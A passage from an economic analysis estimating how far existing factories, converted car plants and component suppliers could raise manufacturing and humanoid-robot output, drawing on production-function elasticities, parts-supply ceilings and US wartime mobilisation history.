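The ceilings differ widely, but the elasticity makes little difference to what the first few million workers could add. Doubling labour raises output to between 1.32 and 1.48 times its present level. The United States doesn't have enough workers to approach the ceiling of 8.5 times present output. Getting halfway there would take about 31 times the present manufacturing labour, and the country has only about 13 people in work for each manufacturing worker. Even with an elasticity of one, where there is no ceiling, producing ten times as much would take 46 times the labour.

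Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate comes from three factors that multiply to 12. If all of that counted as extra labour and the number of machines stayed the same, the formula implies that output would rise to about 1.5 times its current level at an elasticity of 0.3, 2.2 times at 0.5 and 3.2 times at 0.7. This is somewhat unfair to their estimate, because better organisation can also get more out of the machines.

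The ceiling also depends on the machines' share of value added. At an elasticity of 0.5, it equals one divided by that share. Output could reach at most 3.3 times its current level in an industry where machines account for 30% of value added, but only 1.4 times where they account for 70%, as they might in a highly automated plant. Adding workers could therefore raise output much more in hand assembly than in chip-making.

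### Measured elasticities

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity for US manufacturing in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021). They compared the balance between labour and capital at individual plants in high-wage and low-wage places, then added the effect of sales moving between plants that use a lot of labour and plants that use little. They found an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

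*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), a meta-analysis of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors, found a lower figure of about 0.3. The estimates averaged 0.9, but researchers are less likely to publish results that look implausible, such as elasticities below zero, which pushes the published average up. The 0.3 figure corrects for this and for some problems of method.

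Neither figure measures the short run well, because wage differences between places last for decades, which gives firms time to build factories that suit local wages, such as the labour-heavy 1947 steel mill in Binder's example. Economists call factory equipment "putty-clay" because firms can shape it freely before they build it but hardly at all afterwards. When the machine and its running hours are fixed, the elasticity is probably well below 0.5, and close to zero for furnaces and chemical reactors.

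An economy as a whole is a little more flexible than any one machine. Managers can shift work to the plants and products that need the most labor, such as wire harnesses, and repair old equipment they would otherwise scrap. Oberfield and Raval's result includes such shifts, but over a longer period and with new investment.

The formula also describes sudden limits badly, so an elasticity that fits small changes in labour can be far off for large ones. In the lathe workshop, going from ten people on a shift to 18 raised output to 1.4 times its original level, close to the 1.36 that an elasticity of 0.5 gives. The nineteenth person added nothing, but the formula predicts further gains, up to 2.5 times the original output. A lathe that needs half an hour to cut a shaft can make at most 16 in an eight-hour shift, or 1.6 times what it made at the start.

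### Why the two gains cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the gain from longer hours by the gain from the formula would count some of the gain twice. Researchers who measure the elasticity usually count machines, not the hours they run. If plants in low-wage areas hire a second shift, they use more labour per machine, which appears in the data as workers replacing machines. The measured elasticity then already includes some of the gain from extra shifts.

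By adding shifts and helpers, the lathe workshop multiplied its labour by 6.5 and its output by five with the same ten lathes. With *a* at 0.4, no elasticity below one could produce that result, and an elasticity of 0.5 would only double output. Adding a second shift makes labour look like an excellent substitute for lathes, even though workers still need lathes to cut steel.

The calculation works if *K* stands for machine-hours instead of machines. If an assembly industry has five times as much labour and runs its machines 1.7 times as long, each machine-hour gets about 2.9 times as much labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, that raises output per machine-hour about 1.66 times, and total output 2.8 times. Multiplying 1.7 by the table's 1.92 for five times the labour would give 3.3, which is too high because it counts the same people twice, on the night shift and as helpers during the day.

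Even 2.8 is probably too high, because 0.5 is a long-run elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 seems more realistic for machines already in place. At that value, the larger crews would add only about a quarter, and total output would rise to 2.1 times its current level.

### The range with no new machines

The best estimates come from estimating the effects of hours and crews separately for each kind of plant. The gains in the table are judgements based on the survey, the production function and the workshop example.

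| Kind of plant | Longer hours | More output per hour | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous processes, such as steel and basic chemicals | 1–1.05× | 1.05–1.2× | about 1.05–1.25× |
| Machining and assembly on two or three shifts | 1.5–1.7× | 1.1–1.3× | about 1.6–2.2× |
| Workshops on one weekday shift | up to 3.6× | 1.1–1.4× | up to 5× |

Machining and assembly could not sustain such a gain for long if steel and chemical output rose by only a tenth or a quarter. They could use up stocks and waste less, but after that they would have to take materials from other customers. Existing machines across all of manufacturing could therefore probably produce 1.3 to 2 times as much as now, with a best guess of about 1.5. The lower end is close to what managers' emergency estimates imply. The production function alone, with two to five times the labour, gives a similar range of 1.3 to 2.3, although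 its elasticities describe a longer period.

The result could be above 2 if the 55-hour working week is typical of most equipment, and not just of small workshops, because longer hours alone could then more than double output as long as the supply of materials kept pace. A result below 1.3 would be likely if many plants were limited by one machine already running at full capacity, whose output extra workers could not raise.

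Raising output to 1.5 times its present level would take roughly 6 to 16 million more workers in US manufacturing. The lower figure applies if nearly all of them work new shifts, where each adds about as much output as a present worker. The higher figure comes from the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which gives 2.25 times the present labour.

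## Whether existing factories can switch to robots

Running every existing plant harder might raise manufacturing output by about half. Robot output could rise much further, because it is so small today that converting even a few factories would multiply it. Car plants are the usual candidates, since carmakers already build millions of machines from metal, motors, batteries and electronics.

### A billion robots a year

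Shulman told Patel that makers of industrial robots take in tens of billions of dollars a year, while carmakers produce more than 60 million cars and take in over $2 trillion. He said that if the car industry made robots instead, the same total mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, does a similar calculation with 90 million cars of 1,500 kg each and robots of 80 kg. Todd assumes that half the industry's capacity survives the conversion:

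90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg × 50% ≈ 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion. The arithmetic in Shulman's version also works, since 60 million cars weighing 1,500 kg each contain 90 kg of material for each of a billion robots.

Todd thinks the industry could reach this scale in perhaps under five years, mainly because carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. Growing from the 60,000 humanoids projected for 2026 to a billion robots a year in five years would take 14 doublings, or one about every four months. Humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months, from a tiny base. Without car factories, Todd says, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled annually, though advanced AI might make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. Todd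 also says another input, such as a particular sensor, might run short first, and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

The arithmetic is sound, but mass is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. By Shulman's figures, a car sells for about $33,000, or $22 per kilogram. An 80 kg robot at Binder's figure of $30,000 would cost $375 per kilogram, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 today. Most of the difference comes from the joints and sensors, which need a lot of precise machining for very little metal.

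Estimates based on sales value or factory floor space are much lower. For floor space, Denain and Rivière looked at RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility Robotics makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Agility's target is 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year.

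| Basis of comparison | Calculation | Robots a year from the whole car industry |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 135 billion kg at 80 kg each, half lost in conversion | about 840 million |
| Sales | $2 trillion at $30,000 each | about 67 million |
| Factory floor | 90 million cars × 0.09 ÷ 0.1 | about 80 million |

Shulman did consider value, saying that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots but that having AI direct the work would remove most of the wage bill. However, the price of a car also includes wages, so removing them makes both products cheaper. The gap narrows only if robots need more labour per dollar than cars do, which is probably true while companies build robots in small batches.

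It would also narrow as robots became cheaper. Todd expects a robot to cost about $10,000 once production has grown a thousandfold, and eventually $1,000 to $2,000. A $2,000 robot would cost $25 per kilogram, similar to a car. The billion-robot figure therefore applies to a mature industry with cheap joints, and a newly converted industry would probably make less than a tenth as many.

### What a car plant can keep

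Tesla is replacing car assembly lines with robot production lines at its factory in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026) reports that crews dismantled the assembly lines in only 46 days. Tesla then brought in new equipment to build its humanoid, Optimus, including production lines from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints) and other components.

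Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus robot by 21 October, five and a half months after the last car. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that most of a line capable of making a million robots a year was in place. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer". In July he had called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made" (quoted in Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). The robot has about 10,000 unique parts.

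The old lines could make about 100,000 cars a year, so Tesla hopes to make ten robots for every car the same space could produce. If every carmaker could match that, the world's car factories would have room to make 900 million robots a year, close to Todd's figure. Nobody has run a humanoid line at close to this rate, but Tesla's plan suggests that floor space may limit output less than RoboFab implies.

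Tesla kept the building and removed the car assembly lines. How much other carmakers could keep would depend on the type of equipment. McKinsey's analysis supports the entries below for motors and batteries, and the other entries are judgements.

| Car-plant equipment | Use in making robots |
|---|---|
| Buildings, power supply, cranes, loading docks | Nearly all of it carries over |
| Stamping presses, body-welding lines, paint shops | Little use, because a robot has no large sheet-metal body |
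| Electric motor lines | Same processes, with new tooling for smaller motors |
| Battery lines | Cells carry over, but packs need a new shape |
| Gear-cutting machines from transmission plants | Some can cut robot gears, but many are too large or not precise enough |
| Final assembly | Workers, conveyors and hand tools carry over, while fixtures and test stations do not |

The existing equipment that is easiest to switch to robots makes the structure and battery, which are a small part of a robot's cost. According to McKinsey, each accounts for 5–10% of the cost of parts, while actuators account for 40–60%. Car suppliers can make the motors and electronics inside actuators, but most don't have the machines to make the precision gears and screws.

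Conversion would also save less time in some countries than in others. Denain and Rivière estimate that American carmakers can refit a plant's assembly lines in six to ten months, while a new factory takes more than two years. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Chinese companies can build a new factory about as quickly as they can refit an old one, so they would have less reason to stop making cars.

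### Parts in short supply

One reader of Todd's post objected that final assembly rarely limits a factory's output. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, and the reader argued that a robot's joints need far finer machining than anything in an electric car. Each finished robot would also take time to calibrate. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The point about suppliers is a good one, but the 20-year forecast already looks too pessimistic, since makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026.

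To test this, Denain and Rivière divided world output of each major component by the number a robot needs. The resulting ceilings on robot output assume that robot makers get the entire supply. Most components are plentiful. For instance, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The table lists the scarcer parts. Its times for screws, sensors and magnets are rough judgements, and so is its ceiling for magnets.

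| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply | Main machines that make it | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | Gear-cutting and grinding machines | Output of all reducers could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | Precision grinders | As above |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | Gear-cutting machines, or forming presses | As above |
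| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | Machining centres and calibration rigs | About a year |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | Thread grinders | One to two years |
| Rare-earth magnets | About 80 million | Powder presses and sintering furnaces | One to two years for a magnet plant, longer for a mine or refinery |

**Reducers.** A reducer slows a motor's rotation and increases its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's humanoid uses six planetary reducers in joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots. Strain wave reducers are compact and suit wrists and fingers. The 12 million made each year would supply a million robots at 12 each.

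A billion robots with 22 reducers each would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times the present output of all three types. Even Tesla's single line, at its rated output of a million robots a year, would need twice the world's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers if Optimus used as many as this design. Tesla designs its own gearboxes, but it or its suppliers would still have to cut the gears.

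Denain and Rivière think supply could expand quickly. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, a far looser tolerance than computer chips require, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accept low margins. McKinsey is more worried about strain wave reducers, because few companies make them and each expansion needs special tooling, measuring equipment and a long approval process. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up. The two assessments are compatible, since Denain and Rivière's ceilings measure present output, while McKinsey is concerned with how hard it would be to add more.

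A different production method could help more than adding grinders. The German car-parts maker Schaeffler plans to press strain wave gears into shape instead of cutting them, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). The company says this shortens key steps from minutes to seconds, lowers manufacturing costs by more than 25% and uses over 75% less material. Schaeffler has sold more than 2 million pressed gearboxes to carmakers over ten years. That is only about 200,000 a year, but it shows that some car-industry experience carries over to robot joints.

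Extra workers could bring a smaller gain straight away. If reducer plants are typical of machining plants on two or three shifts, fuller staffing could raise their output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The ceiling would then rise from 500,000 humanoids a year to between 800,000 and 1.1 million.

Giving robots more dexterous hands would reduce the number that could be built. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of the latest Optimus and 50 more in its hands. If each of those 50 needed a small strain wave reducer, on top of the 12 in Denain and Rivière's design, present reducer output would supply only about 190,000 robots. Denain and Rivière note that early uses such as warehouse work don't need such hands, and that robots with good software can do precise work with simple grippers. Companies could also save scarce reducers by building simpler robots for lifting and carrying while people are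 available to do the finest handwork.

**Roller screws.** A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, using threaded rollers packed around a central screw. It can carry heavy loads in a small space, which suits a robot's legs. McKinsey considers the risk of a shortage even greater for roller screws than for strain wave reducers, because they have few suppliers, long lead times and hardly any substitutes. Simpler ball screws, which ordinary machine tools also use, could handle lighter loads, and there are enough for 2.5 million humanoids a year. To make more roller screws, a company usually has to buy more thread grinders, which are slow, specialised machine tools. Former office workers could load and watch these grinders but could not cut threads accurately without them.

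**Force sensors** measure how hard a robot is pushing. Without them, it will crush parts and lose its balance. The best ones measure both force and twist along three axes. According to McKinsey, a few specialist companies make them with little automation and have to calibrate them carefully. The car industry can offer almost no help because it uses few such sensors. But extra workers might help more here than in gear grinding, because a calibration rig is much simpler than a grinder and an AI could guide a novice through the steps.

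**Magnets.** Strong compact motors use magnets that contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. The world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, enough for about 80 million humanoids at 3 kg per robot, though electric cars and wind turbines use much of that supply now. Politics is a more immediate obstacle than volume. McKinsey reports that China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining, and that changes to its export licences have already disrupted supply. Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus. An American company with a converted plant and plenty of workers could still have to wait for a Chinese export licence.

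Robot makers' plans vary widely. The American company Figure says its suppliers can scale up to 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years, according to The Robot Report. Tesla aims for ten times that output from one building in about a year. Scaling up is hard partly because, according to McKinsey, suppliers won't pay for large dedicated lines until they have several years of predictable orders, and robot makers can't promise those orders until robots are cheaper. A sudden rise in demand would remove that obstacle, but suppliers would still have to wait for the machines they need for those lines.

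### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these parts limits with two other kinds of evidence. The first is an extrapolation of current trends, which gives about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. They give it little weight because output is still tiny and most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity.

They then suppose that a large jump in robots' abilities makes demand surge at the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 humanoids a year. That starting point looks reasonable. Counterpoint Research's count for the third quarter of 2026 implies a yearly rate of about 64,000, which would exceed 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months.

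The most comparable past surges multiplied yearly growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2. Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year, so a similar surge would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière give as roughly 10 to 30 million.

Their other method estimates output from factories and parts supply, and gives lower figures. Setting up new plants and suppliers' machines would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. On present plans, reducer supply would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then. In a surge, reducer supply could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. The table shows yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

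| Type | From past surges | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million (also wheeled robots) | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Binder's summary of the study gives 5 to 15 million humanoids a year as plausible. In the study, that range is the number of humanoids that reducers could support in a surge, and the upper end of the plausible range for finished robots is 10 million.

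Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor. If car factories make 90 million cars a year at 0.1 cars per square foot, they occupy about 900 million square feet, so about one-eighth of that space would be enough. Denain and Rivière estimate that building new factories on this scale would take about 40,000 construction workers, and that operating staff could train during construction. Millions of former office workers would therefore add little to final assembly. They could help more at the plants that make reducers and screws, and at the machine-tool makers that supply those plants.

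Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Both assumptions make their forecasts cautious for a world in which AI does most desk work. If AI managers got the new plants running six months sooner, and output then grew at the study's surge rates, production at the end of 2030 would be about twice as high. AI could also redesign joints to use fewer scarce parts. Even so, doubling the most optimistic figure in the table would bring output to only 60 million a year, far below a billion.

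### What happens to machines when they change industry

A car plant has the advantage that its owner can plan the conversion. Machines that move between companies lose much more of their value. Ramey and Shapiro (2001) found this in *Displaced Capital* by following more than 20,000 lots of equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California, which were closing in the 1990s because military orders had collapsed after the Cold War. They knew the original price of 127 of the most valuable items, so they could separate the loss due to age from the loss due to changing hands.

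The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for age. More specialised equipment sold for a smaller share. If bought new for $100,000 and resold at once, a machine tool would bring an estimated $38,000, a forklift $59,000, and a profiler only $17,000. Profilers cut pieces of wing and fuselage and can be 75 feet long or more. Few other industries cut such large pieces of metal, so most buyers had no use for a profiler's size and power.

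Other aerospace companies bought 24% of the equipment by value, although they accounted for less than 1% of US equipment purchases. They paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable items. Still, three-quarters of the equipment left the industry. Makers of machinery and metal products, the sort of companies that would make parts for robots, bought 28%.

The resale price understates how useful the machines could be in a boom, because aerospace companies were selling when their whole industry needed less equipment. Economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar analysis for Ramey and Shapiro on 391 used airliners, most of them sold while air travel was growing, and found almost no discount beyond normal ageing. Buyers expanding robot production would bid up the price of any lathe or grinder they could use, but they would have less reason to bid for a wing profiler.

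Other industries could do worse than aerospace. One auctioneer rated how easily equipment could be sold to other sectors at 10 out of 10 for aerospace and 2 for steel. Companies can pay for flexibility in advance. Managers at one car plant told Ramey and Shapiro they had paid 10–15% extra for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure. Even those machines would probably lose some of their value in a new use.

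Reallocating machines was also slow. At the plant with the best records, production and employment fell by about three-quarters over four years before the company decided to close it. The sale began 13 months later. Owners kept idle machines because selling them meant a large loss and orders might recover. High prices for used machines would shorten this wait, but an owner who expected car sales to recover might still keep a half-idle plant.

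### Scrapping and reuse across the economy

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder tests whether reusing old capital could speed up the growth of the whole economy. The model's planner can demolish buildings and equipment in any industry and recover part of their value as construction, machinery or electronics, in the proportions that went into them. For example, recovering the construction part of a car factory frees the same amount of construction work for other uses. This can represent either converting the building or tearing it down and rebuilding.

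Reusing existing factories brings forward the doubling of energy output by a few months at most, even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of their value. Ramey and Shapiro found a recovery of only 28 cents on the dollar, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, mostly in industries that are larger than fast growth requires. Binder gives two reasons why little of this capital can be switched to making robots. Most of it is already used to make things that people need, and the planner in the model can't reduce living standards. Most of the surplus is housing and similar property, which is no use for building factories. Turning a block of flats into a power station would mean making almost everything again, even though the flats contain steel and concrete.

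Binder also let households in the model put off buying durable goods, such as cars and appliances. This had a negligible effect because durable goods make up less than 2% of total consumption in the model. Carmakers could therefore switch much of their capacity to making robots without great hardship, but the economy would gain little extra capacity to build power stations.

### Many robots, little extra output

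A car factory that switches from making $1 billion of cars a year to making $1 billion of robots adds nothing to total output at first, and its output falls while it is shut for refitting.

Switching car factories to robots would raise the output of capital goods, since robots are capital goods and most cars go to households. Shulman puts the car industry at 2–3% of the economy, and capital goods make up about a fifth. Even if households currently bought every car and every car factory switched, output of capital goods would rise by only 10–15%, while robot output could rise a thousandfold.

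Once people had filled the idle night and weekend shifts, each of those robots would either replace a person or need new equipment. Ten million robots at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion. Giving each one $400,000 of buildings and machines, the amount per American factory worker, would cost $4 trillion, more than 13 times as much.

The robots would also need power. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts per robot, ten million would draw only 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. A billion would draw 300 gigawatts if they ran continuously, more than half the average output of all US power stations. The furnaces and machine tools they operated would need additional power. Expanding the power supply would take turbines and large transformers, which car factories have little equipment suited to making.

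Switching too many car plants to making robots could slow growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, motor vehicles make up more than three times their present share of output, because construction and industry need trucks and other vehicles. The car industry would have to make more vehicles for work and fewer for households, so converting all of it would leave builders and mines short of trucks.

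## What past surges in production show

American carmakers switched to other products all at once in 1942, more than two years into the largest industrial expansion the country had seen. That expansion began in conditions similar to those AI could create. Many people were looking for work, with between 11% and 17% of American workers unemployed in 1939, depending on whether people on government work schemes are counted as unemployed. Demand for complicated machines had also suddenly jumped, and there were too few machine tools to build them.

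### American industry from 1939 to 1944

| Year | Manufacturing employees | Industrial output (1939 = 100) | Machine-tool shipments | Main reported shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 10.3 million | 100 | $200 million | Orders |
| 1940 | 11.0 million | 115 | $450 million | Machine tools |
| 1941 | 13.2 million | 149 | $775 million | Machine tools, then skilled workers |
| 1942 | 15.3 million | 183 | about $1.3 billion | Metals, machine tools, supervisors |
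| 1943 | 17.6 million | 219 | about $1.2 billion | Components, then workers |
| 1944 | 17.3 million | 216 | about $0.5 billion | Workers in certain trades and places |

The machine-tool figures up to 1941 come from Time magazine, including *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and the later ones are rounded trade figures for metal-cutting tools. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) gives a higher peak of $1.54 billion for 1942, probably because it includes presses and other forming machines. The output column, from the Federal Reserve's index, is the least certain. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, points out that by 1944 more than half of that index was based on hours worked, which statisticians adjusted upward for an assumed rise in productivity.

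Machine tools ran short first. Aircraft makers began placing large orders for them in February 1940. Toolmakers expanded their floor space by 30% that year, but by December their backlog equalled about a year's work at full capacity, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Field notes that machine tools were still almost the only goods the government rationed when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

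In 1942 steel, copper and aluminium ran short too, and the government took over allocating them. Time's *Kokomo's Count* reported that plants trying to add a third or fourth shift could not find the skilled workers, and that some supervisors worked 70 hours a week to keep production going. Toolmakers still had over $1 billion of unfilled orders that December, about nine months' work, according to *Machine Tools* (1942), a report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age.

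During 1943 the War Production Board, which directed the United States' industrial effort, announced that the country finally had the machine tools it needed. Shortages of components such as motors and valves held up production for at least half of that year. By 1944, according to the Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), labour was the only resource in seriously short supply, and the shortage was more of particular skills in particular places than of people overall.

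Workers ran short last, and the shortage was largely due to the growth of the armed forces from 330,000 people in 1939 to more than 12 million in 1945. Automating offices would instead increase the number of people available for factory work. The early war years, when machines were scarce and workers plentiful, are therefore a better guide to a robot boom than 1944.

New machine tools were slow to affect the supply of weapons. Most weapons in use in 1942 were about six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940, according to Time. Tool shipments peaked in 1942, and the war economy as a whole peaked in November 1943.

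### How toolmakers expanded

Machine-tool makers had to expand before their customers could. In January 1943, machine-tool makers employed four times as many production workers as in January 1939, while durable-goods makers as a whole employed 2.4 times as many, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943). Machine-tool output grew faster than the workforce, increasing by a factor of about 6.5 between 1939 and 1942.

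| Source of growth, 1939–42 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More workers in the industry's own plants | 3.1 |
| Longer working weeks | 1.25 |
| Subcontractors | up to 1.25 |
| Higher prices, better methods, firms from other industries | about 1.35 |
| Together | about 6.5 |

The first two factors come from the bureau's monthly figures. The average workforce grew from 36,600 to about 112,000, and the average week from 43 hours to 53. For subcontracting, the Senate committee heard that in early 1952 outside firms made slightly more than 20% of machine-tool output, a larger share than in 1942. If they made a fifth in 1942 and nothing in 1939, they raised output by a factor of 1.25. The last factor accounts for the rest of the increase, so it would be larger if subcontractors made less than a fifth in 1942.

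Some of the extra workers filled new buildings and others filled idle places in old ones. Time reported that in the spring of 1941, 67 machine-tool plants had 33,236 people on their first shift, 10,541 on the second and 3,035 on the third. The industry then employed about 80,000 production workers, 2.6 times as many as in January 1939. If the 67 plants were typical, and hardly anyone had worked nights in 1939, later shifts multiplied the workforce by 1.4 and larger day shifts multiplied it by the remaining 1.85. The floor space added in 1940 could explain a factor of 1.3 in the day-shift growth, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for people working at machines that had stood idle in the daytime. By this rough count, existing buildings took in twice as many workers as before, and new space raised that total by another 30%.

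Toolmaking was the country's best-known bottleneck in 1941, yet its night shifts were still thinly staffed. Only 20 of the 67 toolmaking plants ran three shifts, and officials thought fuller shifts would make room for 40% more workers. In a survey of 18,000 other factories, the average machine stood idle for 14 hours a day. Toolmakers were paying for more than 12 hours of overtime per worker each week, which suggests they could not find enough skilled people to staff another shift.

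Keeping new workers was difficult too. In a typical month of 1942, toolmakers hired 7.1 people for every 100 they employed and lost 4.8, so they had to hire about three people to add one to their workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) also found high turnover in shipbuilding, where the workforce grew from 63,000 in 1935 to 1.7 million at the end of 1943.

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the toolmaker Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers. It hired nearly 1,000 more by the end of the year. Its efficiency fell from 90 to 57 on the company's scale, because there were too few experienced workers to train the new ones. At that efficiency, and assuming nobody left, 2.7 times as many workers would have produced only about 1.7 times as much.

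Government rules also delayed the Korean War expansion. Officials had frozen machine-tool prices at prewar levels and were slow to give toolmakers priority for steel. Monthly shipments rose from $25 million in July 1950 to only $48 million a year later. The government then raised the price limits, gave the industry better access to materials and guaranteed more than $1 billion of orders, and shipments reached $86 million in January 1952. Guaranteed orders could also raise output from suppliers of robot parts, who are reluctant to build large production lines without them.

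Customers still waited a long time for machine tools. Buick needed 7,296 to make one model of jet engine and had received 1,140 by March 1952. Some smaller manufacturers found unused lathes and grinders in schools, which had acquired them cheaply after the Second World War and could not or would not sell them. An AI with a good inventory of the country's machines could find such idle tools within days, but it would still need the owners' consent to move them.

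### Converting car plants and building new ones

*Conversion*, a 1942 government booklet, estimated that the workers and machines that made $20 billion of goods in 1941 could switch to war production. That $20 billion was about half of the war production the government wanted for 1942.

In January 1942, General Motors assigned five of its eastern plants to build naval aircraft. Their first fighter flew about seven months later, at the end of August, but they completed only a couple of dozen aircraft that year and took more than a year to reach volume production, in 1943. Tesla took five and a half months to go from its last cars at Fremont to early robot production, so conversion today may start about as quickly. In wartime, going from the first unit to thousands took longer than producing the first unit.

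Ford built a new bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, for its largest aircraft project. Work on the plant began in the spring of 1941. The first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942, and the plant reached its goal of about one an hour in 1944. Ford's experience of mass production helped, but the plant could use little of the company's existing equipment.

The government paid for about two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on new war plants. Field calculates how much government-owned factories and equipment added to the capital that private manufacturers owned.

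| Year | Government-owned capital as a share of private capital |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8% |
| 1942 | 27% |
| 1943 | 41% |
| 1944 | 50% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much more each factory produced. If private manufacturing capital was about the same in 1943 as in 1939, total capital had grown about 1.4-fold. Industrial output had grown 2.2-fold by the Federal Reserve's index, so output per unit of capital was nearly 1.6 times its 1939 level. That is close to the best guess that existing factories could produce 1.5 times as much today. But factories had more spare capacity in 1939 than they do now because of the Depression, and the index may exaggerate the growth in output. If true output in 1943 was 10% lower, output per unit of capital grew only about 1.4-fold.

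### The dispute over wartime productivity

Economists disagree about whether past surges in production made factories more efficient. If a surge in robot production brought large efficiency gains, output would grow well beyond what extra workers and machines alone could provide.

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied the aircraft industry using monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the US Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and give the hours of labour that went into each month's last plane, including work on parts made elsewhere, along with the floor space in use and the number of workers on each shift.

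The government gave more orders to plants it already considered efficient, so simply comparing busy plants with quiet ones would be misleading. Ilzetzki therefore relied on changes in military strategy. When the military wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, bomber plants in general received more orders, regardless of how efficient each one was. Ilzetzki estimated the demand facing each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants.

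On average, 10% more demand raised output per hour by about 3.3% within a year. Productivity rose by a similar amount after allowing for floor space and operating hours. In plants that were already running long hours early in the war, the same increase in demand raised output per hour by about 2 percentage points more than in other plants. These plants did more to adopt assembly lines, outsource work and reduce absence.

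Ilzetzki's result is about how strongly each group of plants responded to additional orders, not how much it improved overall. Between 1943 and 1945, the less busy plants improved at least as much as those short of capacity. The busy plants were also older, but Ilzetzki found that age could not explain the difference in response.

Across the whole aircraft industry, labour hours and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942 to their peak, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. Each unit of labour and space therefore produced about 1.4 times as many aircraft. Measured by weight, the gain was about 3.5-fold, but that overstates the improvement because a heavy plane usually takes fewer hours per kilogram than a light one. Even a 1.4-fold gain is large for a few years. Most aircraft makers started the war building planes almost by hand, so they had much to gain from assembly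 lines. Humanoid makers that still work in small batches could make a similar gain, but steel mills and gear plants could not, because they adopted mass production long ago.

Field argues that manufacturing as a whole became less productive. The calculation uses a standard formula:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, measured output as value added, adjusted for inflation with consumer prices, and labour as total hours worked. Capital included government-owned factories. By this measure, productivity grew 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. The fall was steeper during the war, at 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 10% over the three years.

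Field gives three reasons. Companies had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. Materials arrived irregularly, so plants stopped and started, and managers hoarded whatever they could get. Much of what workers learned applied to only one product and lost its value when production ended.

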